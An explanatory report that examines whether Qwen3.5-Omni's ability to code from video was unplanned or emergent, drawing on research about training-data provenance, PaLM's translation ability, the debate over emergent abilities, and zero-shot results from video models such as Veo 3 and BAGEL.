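Neither The Decoder nor eWeek quotes the team saying it didn't train the model for the task. In the one sentence eWeek quotes, Qwen names the capability and says where customers can use it, but doesn't mention training.

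The team wrote that it "observed the emergence" of the ability, which suggests that its members noticed it when they tried the model. This is consistent with the team having built no dataset and set no reward for the whole task, since otherwise it would have had little reason to call the ability emergent. The training data could still have included related tasks or chance examples.

Even the claim about datasets is an inference. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* says that the second stage of pretraining introduced "more diverse multimodal data and tasks", but doesn't list the tasks. The post-training data included conversations that mix modalities, which the report doesn't describe either. The claim about rewards also needs to be qualified, because the coding teacher's reinforcement learning probably shaped the model indirectly.

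### Screenshots paired with code

The Qwen team did plan for its models to write code from pictures. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), which covers an earlier vision-language model from the same family, describes "multimodal coding" data. The team used this data to train the model to convert screenshots of interfaces into HTML and CSS, turn images into editable vector graphics, solve visual programming puzzles, answer programming questions that include pictures, and transcribe flowcharts into code. It also trained the model to convert images of document pages into HTML that records the position of each element, to describe and locate the parts of an interface, and to carry out tasks on websites step by step.

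The Qwen3-VL team reused the code collections from Qwen3 and Qwen3-Coder, so the developers do pass data from one model to the next. This doesn't prove that the screenshots were also used to train Qwen3.5, whose weights were the starting point for Qwen3.5-Omni, but it would be surprising if the developers had dropped them.

If the developers kept the coding tasks listed for Qwen3-VL, the sketch demonstration was a fairly short step from a planned task. The model had to work from a drawing instead of a screenshot, follow spoken instead of typed instructions, and write React instead of plain HTML and CSS. The Snake demonstration was a longer step, because none of the listed tasks involves video.

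Other groups were building similar training sets by the middle of 2025. *VisCodex* (2025) describes one that combines web pages, charts paired with the Python code that draws them, and StackOverflow questions that include images. *ScreenCoder* (2025) pairs interface designs with code and uses the pairs to train an earlier Qwen vision-language model. The paper states that this model had never been exposed to the task. Outsiders can't confirm that without Alibaba's training data, and the later Qwen3-VL data is a reason to be careful with such statements.

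### Filmed programming lessons

A programming lesson can closely resemble the task by accident if the teacher says "now we'll put a button under the heading", points at the page, and types the code. The Qwen team doesn't say whether its 100 million hours of audio-visual material include such lessons, but it lists "instructional content" among the video sources for Qwen3-VL.

We can roughly estimate how many there might be. At the 650 or so tokens per frame estimated earlier, and one frame a second, the 0.29 trillion tokens of video with sound would come to about 120,000 hours. Smaller frames or a lower frame rate would mean more hours. If one hour in a thousand were a programming lesson, the model would have trained on 120 hours of lessons, which would contain about 7,000 code changes at one a minute. One in a thousand is only a guess, but even a very small share would leave a fair number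 of examples.

These examples may be less useful than one would expect from their number. The Thinker writes text, so in pretraining it presumably learns to predict the text that goes with a video. The code in a lesson, however, appears on screen as a picture. The lesson is an example of writing code only if the accompanying text includes the code, perhaps in a caption that transcribes the screen. A caption such as "the presenter adds a button" would teach the model to recognise the change but not to program it.

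Written material may be a better source. The StackOverflow questions used in *VisCodex* are real posts in which people shared an image and discussed code. A model trained on enough web pages with their images could have learned from many such posts before any developer decided to collect them.

### How PaLM learned to translate

The closest precedent is the unplanned ability of PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters, to translate between languages. Its developers had not deliberately included translation examples in its training data. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) looked for such examples in the 780 billion tokens of that data.

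The researchers divided the data into pieces of up to 2,048 tokens and used software to label the language of each token. About 1.4% of the pieces were bilingual, meaning they contained a stretch of English and a stretch of one of 44 other languages. Of 100 English-French pieces the researchers read, only 20 contained translations. Another 55 had text in both languages with no translation between them, such as a French book title in an English article, 20 had text with related meanings, and 5 were errors.

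To count translations across the whole collection, the researchers converted each sentence in the bilingual pieces into a vector representing its meaning, then looked for close matches between the two languages. They found more than 30 million sentence pairs, and 0.34% of all pieces contained at least one. Each of the 44 languages had thousands of pairs, and the most common had over a million. These are minimum figures because the search covered only pairs with English and couldn't detect translations shorter than a sentence.

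The pairs were also good training material. A small translation system trained from scratch on 3.3 million of the French-English pairs scored 37.3 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale of 0 to 100. The same system scored 38.1 when trained on an equal number of pairs from a standard translation dataset.

In their search, Briakou and colleagues also found that many web pages label translations with the target language's native name, such as "Français:". Researchers usually prompted PaLM with the English name, such as "French:". When Briakou and colleagues used the native name instead, translations out of English improved by about 14 points on a related 100-point measure, mostly because PaLM answered in the right language more often.

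None of this shows that PaLM learned to translate from those examples. To test this, the team trained new models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, removing one kind of text at a time and replacing it with other text so that every model trained on the same amount. The table gives BLEU scores for translating French, German, Spanish and Italian into English, with no examples in the prompt.

| Training data | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
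|---|---|---|
| Everything | 12.5 | 24.0 |
| Translations removed | 5.1 | 22.2 |
| All bilingual text removed | 3.9 | 22.4 |
| All non-English text removed | 1.1 | 17.3 |

Translations made up only 0.5% of the training data, but the smaller model lost more than half its score without them. The larger one lost less than a tenth. With five example translations in the prompt, the losses were 5.9 and 3.0 points. (The published five-example scores for the bottom two rows are identical for every group of languages, which looks like a copying error, so the table leaves them out.)

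Small differences in these scores may be chance. On 11 less common languages, the larger model's score rose from 10.2 to 11.9 when the researchers removed the rest of the bilingual text along with the translations, and there is no obvious reason why less bilingual text would help. The filters also missed some text, which may partly explain why a model trained almost entirely on English could translate at all. Briakou and colleagues note that it could translate only languages written in the Latin alphabet, where shared words and spellings might help.

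Given these counts, we can't safely assume that a large collection lacks examples of a task just because nobody added them deliberately. But finding examples doesn't prove that the ability came from them, since the larger model in the removal experiment did nearly as well without most of them. Qwen3.5-Omni is far larger than either model, so it might depend on chance examples even less. However, two model sizes and one task are weak evidence for that prediction, and the 8-billion-parameter models probably had too little training for their size.

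### Does frequency in the data predict success?

Models may do well on a supposedly new test because its subject is common in their training data. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) tested this for image models. A "zero-shot" task is one the model was not specifically trained to do. The researchers counted how often concepts appeared in four collections of captioned images and compared the counts with performance on 17 classification tests and two retrieval tests. They also studied models that generate pictures. They concluded that steady gains in accuracy require exponentially more examples. If ten times as many pictures of an aircraft raise accuracy by a few points, raising it by the same amount again takes another tenfold increase.

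This is a good reason to distrust the phrase "zero-shot", but it applies less directly to writing code from video, which combines several skills. The training data could contain plenty of examples of each skill but none of the combination. Counting images also leaves out what a model learns from text. Han, Tong and colleagues found in 2025, for example, that learning from code helps with visual reasoning.

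### Four ways to check

Researchers with access to the training data can choose between several methods.

| Method | What it requires | What a positive result shows | What a negative result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the data | The training data | Examples of the task were there | Examples that the search couldn't recognise |
| Tracing an answer | The training data, indexed | The wording of the answer was there | Sources with different wording |
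| Estimating influence | The training data and the model's weights | Which examples probably affected an answer | Small effects from a great many examples |
| Filtering and retraining | The training data and a lot of computing power | How much the ability depended on the examples | Examples that the filter missed |

Tracing is the fastest way to check a particular answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) searches trillions of training tokens for the wording of a model's output. It uses a suffix array, a sorted index of every position in the text. Each step of a search halves the remaining index, so about 42 steps are enough for 4 trillion tokens. Starting from each word of the answer, the tool finds the longest passage that matches the training text exactly, then discards any match that lies inside a longer one (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). In an answer about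 Celine Dion, the matches include "Her career took off when she won the 1988". Such a match proves that the training data contained those words, but not that the model learned them from a particular page, since many pages may contain the same phrase.

Exact matching works badly for code because programmers can rename variables without changing what a program does. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that when variables and functions were renamed, OLMoTrace did better than a rival method on snippets of 7 tokens but far worse on snippets of more than 15. Each new name breaks a long match into short ones, which many unrelated programs share. If Qwen3.5-Omni had copied a Snake game and changed the names, this kind of search could easily miss the source.

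The training data surely contains Snake games written in text, so tracing the model's code to one of them would only confirm that the model can remember code, not whether it had seen the task. To find examples of the task, researchers would have to look for recordings in which somebody asks for a change and the accompanying text contains the resulting code. This search would take several steps, like the one on PaLM.

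Influence estimates are meant to identify the training examples that caused an answer, even if the wording is different. *TRAK* (2023) describes a way to test this with facts. The researchers train a language model further on a set of abstracts and pick out the facts that it gets right only afterwards. They then check whether the method retrieves the abstracts that state those facts. A single abstract may be enough to teach a fact, but an ability such as writing code from video could depend a little on millions of examples of speech, pictures and code. In that case, a ranking of the most influential examples would be much harder to interpret.

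The only direct way to measure what a model can do without examples of the task is to filter them out of the training data and retrain. For Qwen3.5-Omni, the filter would also have to cover the training data of Qwen3.5, because otherwise the new model would start with whatever Qwen3.5 had learned from screenshots, lessons and programming forums.

### Why outsiders can't check a closed model

All of these methods require the training data, which Alibaba has not published. Releasing only the model's weights would not be enough. The same doubt applies to Veo 3, Google's closed video generator. Customers can test such a model with unusual requests. Success on a request that almost certainly has no precedent would be good evidence of generalisation, but it wouldn't show that the training data lacked more ordinary examples.

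Alibaba could narrow the question without releasing anything. If its staff checked 3,000 randomly chosen training videos and found no programming lessons, they could say with 95% confidence that lessons made up less than 0.1% of the collection. That would still allow for the 120 hours in the estimate above, so they would also need to search specifically for lessons, for example by looking for videos that show a code editor while somebody speaks. If they found lessons paired with code, they could train two small models, one with the lessons and one without, and compare them on the Snake request.

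## Does the ability appear suddenly as models grow?

Threshold emergence is easier to check than a claim about training data, because researchers only need to run the same test on models of several sizes. But they still disagree about what the results mean.

### The jumps reported in 2022

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) plotted test scores against the computation used in training, and found dozens of tasks on which small models did no better than chance and large ones did much better. On one of these, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects called MMLU, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer scored no better than random guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion scored well above it.

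Results on another test, Word in Context, show that a flat curve can be misleading. GPT-3 scored no better than chance even at 175 billion parameters, and its developers suspected that the model's design or training objective was the cause. PaLM, which had a broadly similar design, later beat chance at 540 billion. Wei and colleagues caution that the size at which an ability appears is not fixed, since a smaller model may gain it from better training data.

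### How a score can turn steady progress into a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that many of these jumps come from the choice of score. They start from a scaling law in which a model's average prediction error per token falls smoothly as the number of parameters, *N*, grows. The chance of getting one token right is then

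p = exp(−(*N*/*c*)^α)

where *c* is a positive constant and α is a negative one, so *p* rises smoothly towards 1. If an answer has *L* tokens and earns credit only when all of them are right, its expected score is about *p*ᴸ. If the score is instead the number of wrong tokens, it is about *L*(1 − *p*). The model is the same in both cases, but the first score stays near zero for a long time and then shoots up, while the second improves steadily.

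The same arithmetic applies to editing a web page from a recording. Requests in Omni2Web have about 15 steps on average. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, an entire 15-step edit succeeds with probability *p*¹⁵.

| Chance of getting a step right | Average number right out of 15 | Chance that all 15 are right |
|---|---|---|
| 43% | 6.5 | about 3 in a million |
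| 60% | 9.0 | 0.05% |
| 80% | 12.0 | 3.5% |
| 90% | 13.5 | 21% |
| 95% | 14.3 | 46% |
| 99% | 14.9 | 86% |

The first row roughly matches the best result in direct editing, where Gemini 3.5 Flash got 42.59% of the scored steps fully right. A successor could nearly double that rate to 80% and still complete only 3.5% of pages perfectly. Going from 80% to 95% would add only about two correct steps per page, but it would raise the chance of a perfect page to 46%.

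### Testing the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their argument on four sizes of GPT-3, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. Accuracy on longer answers jumped as the models grew when the whole answer had to be right, but the jump disappeared when they counted wrong digits in the same outputs. After generating more test questions, they also found that even the small models scored above chance. Earlier tests had too few questions to detect such low success rates.

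They then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that had supplied many of the reported jumps. In a hand-labelled list of jumps, only four of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred scores appeared, and two of those accounted for over 92% of the cases. These two were exact matching and a score that gives full credit if the model assigns its highest probability to the right option, and none otherwise. When the researchers rescored tasks for the LaMDA family of models with the Brier score, which measures the squared error in a model's probabilities, the jumps disappeared.

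Some jumps may also be flukes. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that BIG-Bench has so many combinations of task, score and model family that a few would look sudden by chance. (They put the number at about a million, although the figures they give multiply to about 88,000.)

Schaeffer and colleagues also deliberately produced jumps in vision models, where they knew of no earlier reports of jumps. One set of networks compressed and reconstructed small photographs, and their error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers instead counted only the photographs whose error was below a cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. Image classifiers showed a similar jump when they got credit only for classifying several images in a row correctly. These results show that scoring can create a jump, but not that it created every jump in language models, and the researchers explicitly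 don't claim that it did.

The two sides agreed more than their titles suggest. Wei and colleagues had already warned in 2022 that scoring by exact match could hide gradual gains, and had found that prediction error on six BIG-Bench tasks was improving even in models that still scored near chance. They thought this explanation was incomplete because scores also jumped on classification tasks, which don't require a long answer. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that picking one option also imposes a cutoff. In a choice between two options, going from 49% to 51% confidence in the right one turns a wrong answer into a correct one.

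### Thresholds that survive a change of score

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) gave a stronger reply in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models, ranging from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same collection of text. They compared the models by pre-training loss, the average prediction error during training, rather than by size.

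On eight of the 12 test sets, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, which cover exams and mathematical word problems in English and Chinese, every model stayed near chance until its loss fell to about 2.2. This threshold was the same for models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, so on these tests a small model with enough training could outperform a larger model with less training.

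Du and colleagues repeated the two exam tests with continuous scores. The probability that the models gave to the right answer also stayed flat until the loss reached the threshold, but the Brier score, where lower is better, was already improving before then. Du and colleagues discount this earlier improvement, with some justification, since a model can improve its Brier score a lot just by becoming less sure of itself. On a question with four options, a model that is certain of a wrong answer scores 2, and a model that gives each option 25% scores 0.75.

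Scores rose gradually after the threshold. This is evidence that the models gained an ability they had lacked, but not that they mastered it all at once.

Studies of small models provide some support. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) tested whether models could resume a sequence from earlier in their input. Models of different sizes mostly acquired this ability at about the same loss, although the smallest differed on one measure. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures of a model, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same time. All-or-nothing scoring can't explain abrupt changes in continuous measures. However, neither study shows how common such changes are in models as large as Qwen3.5-Omni.

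### Training the same model more than once

Most scaling curves have one model at each size, so they don't show how much the results depend on chance. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on addition from hundreds of random seeds, which set the network's starting values and the order of the examples. They trained the models on sums of up to 35 digits and tested them on sums of 40 digits.

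At many model sizes, the results fell into two clusters, in which some models could do the longer sums and others could barely do them. The share of successful runs rose fairly steadily with model size, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. Someone who trained one model at each size could therefore see a sudden jump, a smooth rise or even a fall, depending on the random seeds. The two clusters remained when the researchers used a continuous measure of error.

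There was also a real minimum size. Successful runs suddenly became possible once the models had three layers, or two attention heads per layer. (An attention head is a part of the network that selects which earlier tokens to draw on.) But that minimum was well below the size at which most runs succeeded, so estimating it from the jump on an ordinary scaling curve would have given too large a size.

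Training large models hundreds of times was too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small text model from Alibaba. They reset its final attention layer and its output layer, then retrained it from 80 random seeds on news mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most runs scored close to zero. At 10%, the runs split into a cluster near zero and a cluster at or above 25%, the score expected from guessing. Above 20%, all of them scored around 25% or better. The 1.5-billion-parameter version reached that point with only 10%. Much of the split came from whether the model learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, rather than whether it knew the subjects, so it is weaker evidence about harder skills.

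Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the cause inside the network. They used Pythia, a set of open models with copies saved throughout training, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. One task was to predict the next token in a repeated sequence. All the models at the two largest sizes learned it, while some smaller ones never did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average, but the timing varied a lot between seeds.

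The probability of the right token stayed very low, then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next. Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the copy saved after the jump and imposed them on the one saved before it. This recovered most of the improvement, so the jump evidently depended on the model learning which tokens to attend to. The copies were mostly 1,000 training steps apart, so the change may have been less abrupt than it appears, but all-or-nothing scoring didn't cause it.

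In their experiments with artificial data, a longer input could turn smooth learning into abrupt learning. This could matter for understanding pointing in a video, because a model working out what "this" means in a two-minute recording has to find a few relevant tokens among roughly 80,000, assuming one frame a second and 650 tokens per frame. The ability to follow a cursor could therefore plausibly appear suddenly, though these experiments used only short patterns in text and simple symbols.

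Even a real jump in performance would not by itself meet the stricter definition of emergence used by Krakauer and colleagues. They give the example of a program that does nothing useful until the programmer adds the last loop. Its performance then jumps, but nobody would call that emergence. The attention patterns are closer than a benchmark curve to the evidence Krakauer and colleagues want, because the patterns concern what happens inside the model, but they may not amount to a new and simpler description of it.

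### When seeing, hearing and coding must all succeed

Writing code from video needs several skills at once, so their success rates multiply even when the request has only one step. If seeing, hearing and coding each succeed 50% of the time, and independently, all three succeed together 12.5% of the time. At 80% each, the combined rate is 51%, and at 95% it is 86%. The combined rate rises more steeply than the rate for any single skill, but the rise is hardly sudden.

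A long request is much less forgiving. If each of 15 steps needs all three skills, the model has to succeed 45 times:

- With each skill at 90%, the whole request succeeds 0.9% of the time.
- At 95%, it succeeds 10% of the time.
- At 99%, it succeeds 64% of the time.

If hearing is the only skill holding the model back on a one-step request, and seeing and coding stay fixed, the success rate is proportional to hearing accuracy. It can jump only if hearing improves sharply. A sudden gain on something like the sketch demonstration would therefore be harder to explain by multiplying success rates than a sudden gain on a 15-step edit.

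All of this assumes independence, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit is false even for the digits of a sum. They found the assumption close enough for arithmetic, where accuracy fell with answer length about as the formula predicts. It is probably a worse approximation for page edits.

Some steps are harder than others. Han and colleagues report that Gemini 3.5 Flash, editing directly, got 23% of moves and 59% of font changes right. But mixing easy and hard steps within a page makes little difference to the chance of getting the whole page right. With ten steps at 95% accuracy and five at 80%, the average is 90% and the chance of a perfect page is 20%, compared with 21% if all fifteen steps were at 90%.

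Differences between recordings matter far more. If a model gets 99% of steps right on half the recordings and 81% on the other half, the average is again 90%, but the share of perfect pages is 45%. Recordings in Omni2Web vary like this to some extent. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 51.17 on edit fidelity overall but 39.74 on the 481 recordings where the fewest targets could be identified from the transcript and source code.

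Steps also affect one another. If the model puts a block in the wrong place, a later request to change "the one next to it" may also go wrong. But a mistake can disappear if the speaker cancels the step. Han and colleagues exclude 2,525 cancelled steps when scoring edited pages, so the 42.59% covers about 12.4 steps per recording, not 15. Using 12.4 steps raises the calculated chance of a perfect page from 3 in a million to about 25 in a million.

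If every recording were either entirely right or entirely wrong, the share of perfect pages would be about 43%. The true figure must lie between these extremes, but the published scores don't show where, because they give partial credit. A perfect page must also have no unwanted changes, and that requirement would lower the figure further.

### Why a jump can still matter

A jump that comes from multiplication is real, even though it is predictable in principle. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* argues that the dispute is partly about what a score means for actual mastery of a task. Someone who checks every change would find 14 correct steps out of 15 very useful. Partial credit describes that result well, and this person would see steady progress across a series of models. But if someone wants to publish the page without checking it, one broken button may ruin the whole page, so they would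 see a fairly sudden change across the same models.

A safety evaluator often has reason to think like the second person. If a harmful task has 15 steps and a failure at any of them stops it, a model that gets 80% of steps right will rarely finish. A later model that gets 95% right will finish nearly half the time. An evaluator who recorded only completed tasks would have had little warning of this. One who recorded the share of steps done correctly would have seen the model getting close.

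Small tests make this worse. At 70% per step, a model completes about one 15-step task in 200, so it would fail every task in a 100-task test about 62% of the time, and the evaluator might conclude that the ability was absent. Retries also matter if somebody can tell when an attempt has worked. At 80% per step, 20 independent attempts at a 15-step task give about a 51% chance of at least one success.

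Partial credit can also mislead, since a model may do well on 14 easy steps but be unable to do the last one. Estimating its success on the whole task by multiplying its average success rate across the steps would then overstate the danger. It is safer to report both the partial-credit and whole-task scores, along with the step at which each attempt failed.

### What would show a threshold in Qwen3.5-Omni?

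The Qwen team published no scores for writing code from video across a series of model sizes, or across saved copies from a single training run, so there isn't enough public evidence to tell whether the ability appeared suddenly in Qwen3.5-Omni. A working Snake game from one large model is equally compatible with a sharp threshold, steady improvement and a lucky run.

Testing Flash as well as Plus would help only a little. If Flash failed and Plus succeeded, two results couldn't show whether the ability rose steeply or gradually between them. A useful test would need perhaps five or six model sizes trained with the same recipe. The team would have to give every model the same recordings and score individual steps, each component skill and the finished page.

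| Result across the series | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Perfect pages jump while the step rate rises steadily | Many steps multiplied together |
| The step rate stays near zero until models of every size reach about the same loss | A threshold in training loss |
| Models of the same size split into successes and failures | Chance differences between training runs |
| One skill, such as following the cursor, jumps and the whole task follows | A threshold in that skill |

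More than one of these could be true. Testing the third would require several training runs at each size, which is realistic only for small models.

Testing saved copies from one training run would cost less than training new models, because the Qwen team may already have the copies. But a copy taken before post-training might fail only because it hasn't learned to follow requests, so the team would have to give each copy the same short instruction training before testing it. The team would also need about 600 test requests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success from a model that completes one task in 200.

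## What other unplanned abilities has mixed training produced?

Developers of other models, like those of Qwen3.5-Omni, have reported abilities that they say they didn't train for. Some of the reports include measurements, which makes them useful for comparison. In each case it matters what the developers trained the model to do, what else it turned out to do, how they measured that ability, and what else could explain the result.

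### A video generator that solves mazes

Google trained Veo 3 on an enormous amount of web material to generate and continue video. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025), Wiedemer, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind used it for tasks that have little to do with making films. They gave the model a picture and a written instruction, and treated the eight-second video it produced as its answer. To detect edges, for example, they asked for every edge to turn into a black outline while the objects faded away. To solve a maze, they asked for a red circle to slide along the white path to a green one.

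The researchers generated 18,384 videos. They used 744 of them for a broad survey of 62 tasks, with 12 videos per task, and judged these videos themselves. The rest covered seven tasks that they measured more carefully, usually with ten attempts per image. A selection from the survey follows.

| Task | Successful videos out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Sharpening a blurred photo | 12 |
| Detecting edges | 11 |
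| Driving a robot to a marked area | 7 |
| Covering each object in its own flat colour (segmentation) | 4 |
| Leading a mouse through a maze to some cheese | 2 |
| Popping numbered bubbles in order | 1 |
| Colouring a black-and-white photo | 1 |

Wiedemer and colleagues take any success rate above zero as a sign that the model has the ability, and a rate near 100% as a sign that it is reliable. One success in 12 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.2% to 38%, so we can conclude very little from the last two rows. The measured rate also depends heavily on what counts as success. In 11 of 12 videos, a person used a tool to get a walnut out of an aquarium, but in 10 of those 11 the tool passed through the glass.

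Given ten attempts at each 5×5 maze, Veo 3 found a valid path at least once for 78% of the mazes. Veo 2, which Google had announced about five months earlier, did so for 14%. Success rates for a single attempt are probably lower. If the attempts are independent, those rates could average as little as 14% for Veo 3 and 1.5% for Veo 2.

Allowing ten attempts can make other scores look better than they are. In one test, Veo 3 had to pick out all the animals in a picture and line them up, and the software checked only whether the number was right. Veo 3 scored up to 93% with ten attempts. But there were between one and nine animals, so ten random guesses would include the right number 69% of the time, which is about how well Veo 2 did.

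Veo 3 didn't beat specialised software at the older computer-vision tasks. In edge detection, it scored 0.77 out of 1 with ten attempts, while the best dedicated system scores 0.90. In segmentation, it scored 0.74, about the same as Google's image editor Nano Banana at 0.73. Veo 3's segmentation score uses the best frame from ten videos, which a user could identify only by already knowing the correct segmentation.

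The language model that rewrites prompts before they reach Veo may have solved some of the tasks. Wiedemer and colleagues think this is likely for the small Sudoku puzzles, where 8 of 12 videos were right. They found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that accepts images, could not reliably solve the mazes, the robot task or a symmetry task from the picture alone, so the rewriter is unlikely to have solved those three. They don't report the same check for most of the other tasks.

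The training videos may also have contained similar material. Veo 3 segmented objects better on a green background than on a white one (0.74 versus 0.66), and the researchers suggest that this is because green screens are so common. The web also has plenty of maze-solving videos, but as with Qwen3.5-Omni, outsiders can't search the training data to find out how many it included.

### What later tests of video models found

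*Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (Guo, Chen et al., 2025) tested Veo 3 on harder problems in 12 categories, from geometry to medical images, with six videos generated for each prompt. Veo 3 could follow a short path with few branches and focus on a large, obvious object. It failed almost every time on long routes with many branches. In a task that involved moving a cucumber, it created a new one instead of moving the original. It also did badly at operating software, missing the correct place to click in all three published examples and sometimes inventing icons.

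Guo and colleagues conclude that such models are "not yet reliable" as reasoners on their own. This conflicts with the Google paper less than it seems to, because the Google team asked whether Veo 3 could ever do a task, while Guo and colleagues asked whether anyone could depend on it. Guo and colleagues also used few examples, and most were harder than Google's.

A video can reach the right ending in an impossible way, for example when a ball passes through the wall of a maze. In an initial test in *Beyond the Last Frame* (2025), Veo 3.1 scored 66% and OpenAI's Sora 2 scored 70% when only the last frame counted, but both fell below 30% when the whole video had to be valid. Google's maze result avoids this problem because software checked the path for illegal moves, but the animal-counting test used only the last frame.

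*VGI-Bench* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) builds this distinction into its scoring. Its 27 tasks include untying a knot and finding a way through a maze. One score records whether the video completes the task, partly completes it or fails. The other is an average over a checklist of rules, where each rule earns 1/(*x* + 1) points if the video breaks it *x* times. The final score is the product of the two. A video that finishes the task but breaks one of two rules once would get three-quarters of the marks, and a video in which nothing moves would get few or none, however many rules it respects.

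Seedance 2.0, from ByteDance, scored highest, with 51.0 out of 100. Veo 3.1 scored 32.0, and on rule-based puzzles it fell from 31.8 at the easiest level to 13.5 at the hardest. These scores partly reflect how He and colleagues chose the tasks, and they are not success rates. They kept a task only if at least one current model could solve an easy version and at least one could not. They also used realistic pictures, because models failed more often on line drawings. Some of the poor results in earlier tests may have come from unfamiliar-looking pictures rather than weak reasoning. *ViGoR-Bench* (2026) found that only the top models, such as Sora 2 Pro, could produce accurate results on physical and symbolic problems.

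Researchers also disagree about how a video model reaches an answer. Wiedemer et al. propose that it works through a problem frame by frame, much as a language model can write out its reasoning, a process they call "chain-of-frames". *Demystifying Video Reasoning* (2026) disputes this for diffusion models, which start from random noise and clean up the clip over a series of steps. Its experiments suggest that most of the reasoning happens across those steps. He et al. found that later steps mainly refine an early guess and rarely correct its mistakes. This may partly explain why long mazes are so difficult, since a wrong turn in the early guess is likely to remain.

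Unless Google says more about the training data for Gemini Omni, its newer video model, there is no good reason to count the model's ability to restyle video as unplanned. It would count as another case if the model had learned to do this without paired examples, meaning the same clip before and after an edit. Google's statements in eWeek's *Google’s Gemini Omni Wants to ‘Create Anything’ From AI Video Prompts* describe what users can do, such as replacing a background or changing the camera angle in conversation, but not how Google trained the model. The Next Web's *Google launches Gemini Omni Flash, a conversational video-generation model* adds that Google did not disclose the benchmarks it used to compare the model with Veo 3.

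### The order in which BAGEL learned to edit

BAGEL, an open model from ByteDance, can both interpret and generate images. *Emerging Properties in Unified Multimodal Pretraining* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested copies of the model saved during training. The paper calls an ability emerging if it is absent early in training and present later. This definition depends on training time rather than model size, and planned abilities can also meet it.

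The developers clearly planned for image editing, since the training data included public editing datasets. The saved copies show the order in which the skills appeared. The table gives the amount of training the model needed to reach 85% of its best score on each kind of test.

| Skill | Training tokens, in trillions |
|---|---|
| Understanding images | 0.18 |
| Generating images from text | 0.68 |
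| Simple editing | 2.64 |
| Editing that needs reasoning | 3.61 |

One request in the BAGEL paper is to surround a statue with the national flower of the country that invented sushi. The model has to work out that this means cherry blossom, then add it without spoiling the statue. Before about 3.5 trillion training tokens, BAGEL mostly returned the original picture with few changes. Late in training, its score on a set of 350 difficult edits, graded by GPT-4o, rose from 15 to 45 out of 100.

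The order fits the idea that the model combines skills it already has, because an edit needs both understanding and generation. A further experiment supports this idea. BAGEL receives each input picture in two forms, one that preserves fine visual detail and one from an encoder that captures what the picture shows. Removing the second form hardly affected simple editing but lowered the score for difficult edits by 16%.

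A change in the training data could also explain the late rise. According to the training recipe, the developers raised the resolution after 2.5 trillion tokens (3 trillion in the discussion of the results). At the same point, they tripled the share of web material that mixes pictures and text for image generation, from 5% to 15%. This category seems to include the editing datasets. If these are shares of tokens, the model processed about 0.13 trillion tokens of this material in the first 2.5 trillion, and another 0.17 trillion in the next 1.1 trillion. It may have improved at difficult edits because relevant examples suddenly became much more frequent. Deng and colleagues point out that the higher resolution had little effect on simple editing, but they don't report a run in which the data mixture stayed the same.

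The 85% figures can't show that the rise was sudden, either. A score that rose linearly from zero over all 5.1 trillion tokens would reach 85% of its final value at 4.3 trillion, later than any skill in the table did.

The developers trained BAGEL to move through scenes using only real street footage, and it could then do the same in ink paintings, cartoons and video games. This may be its best example of an unplanned ability, though it is a smaller one. The paper shows it only with example pictures, so readers can't tell how often it works.

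### One voice in 29 languages

The Qwen team reported another case of transfer in Qwen3.5-Omni, this time with a table of results. It first trained the Talker, the part of the system that produces speech, on more than 20 million hours of multilingual speech. In the last stage, it fine-tuned the model to speak in particular voices, using only monolingual recordings. The finished model could use those voices in all 29 languages that the team tested. The team planned for the model to speak these languages, but it presents the transfer of a voice to languages missing from that voice's recordings as generalisation.

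To measure this, the team had a speech recogniser transcribe the generated speech and counted the errors per 100 words. These are some of the error rates in the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report*.

| Language | Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | ElevenLabs | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-Audio | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.839 | 1.126 | 0.953 | 1.050 | 1.429 |
| Korean | 1.309 | 3.981 | 4.110 | 3.999 | 3.635 |
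| Thai | 1.653 | 114.813 | 2.539 | 4.430 | 1.811 |
| Hindi | 6.776 | 6.388 | 6.596 | 7.191 | 6.146 |
| Danish | 7.183 | 2.604 | 3.876 | 3.846 | 4.951 |

Plus had the lowest error rate in 10 of the 29 languages. In Hindi it came fourth of the five systems, although they were all close together, and in Danish it came last by a wide margin. (The ElevenLabs rate for Thai can exceed 100 because extra words count as errors. That system presumably doesn't support the language.)

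The error rate measures whether the recogniser could make out the words, not whether the voice still sounds like the same person, which is what was supposed to transfer. A separate test measured similarity by having the model imitate a voice from a short sample, and Plus beat both MiniMax and ElevenLabs in 15 of 20 languages. But in that test, the sample and the generated speech were apparently in the same language.

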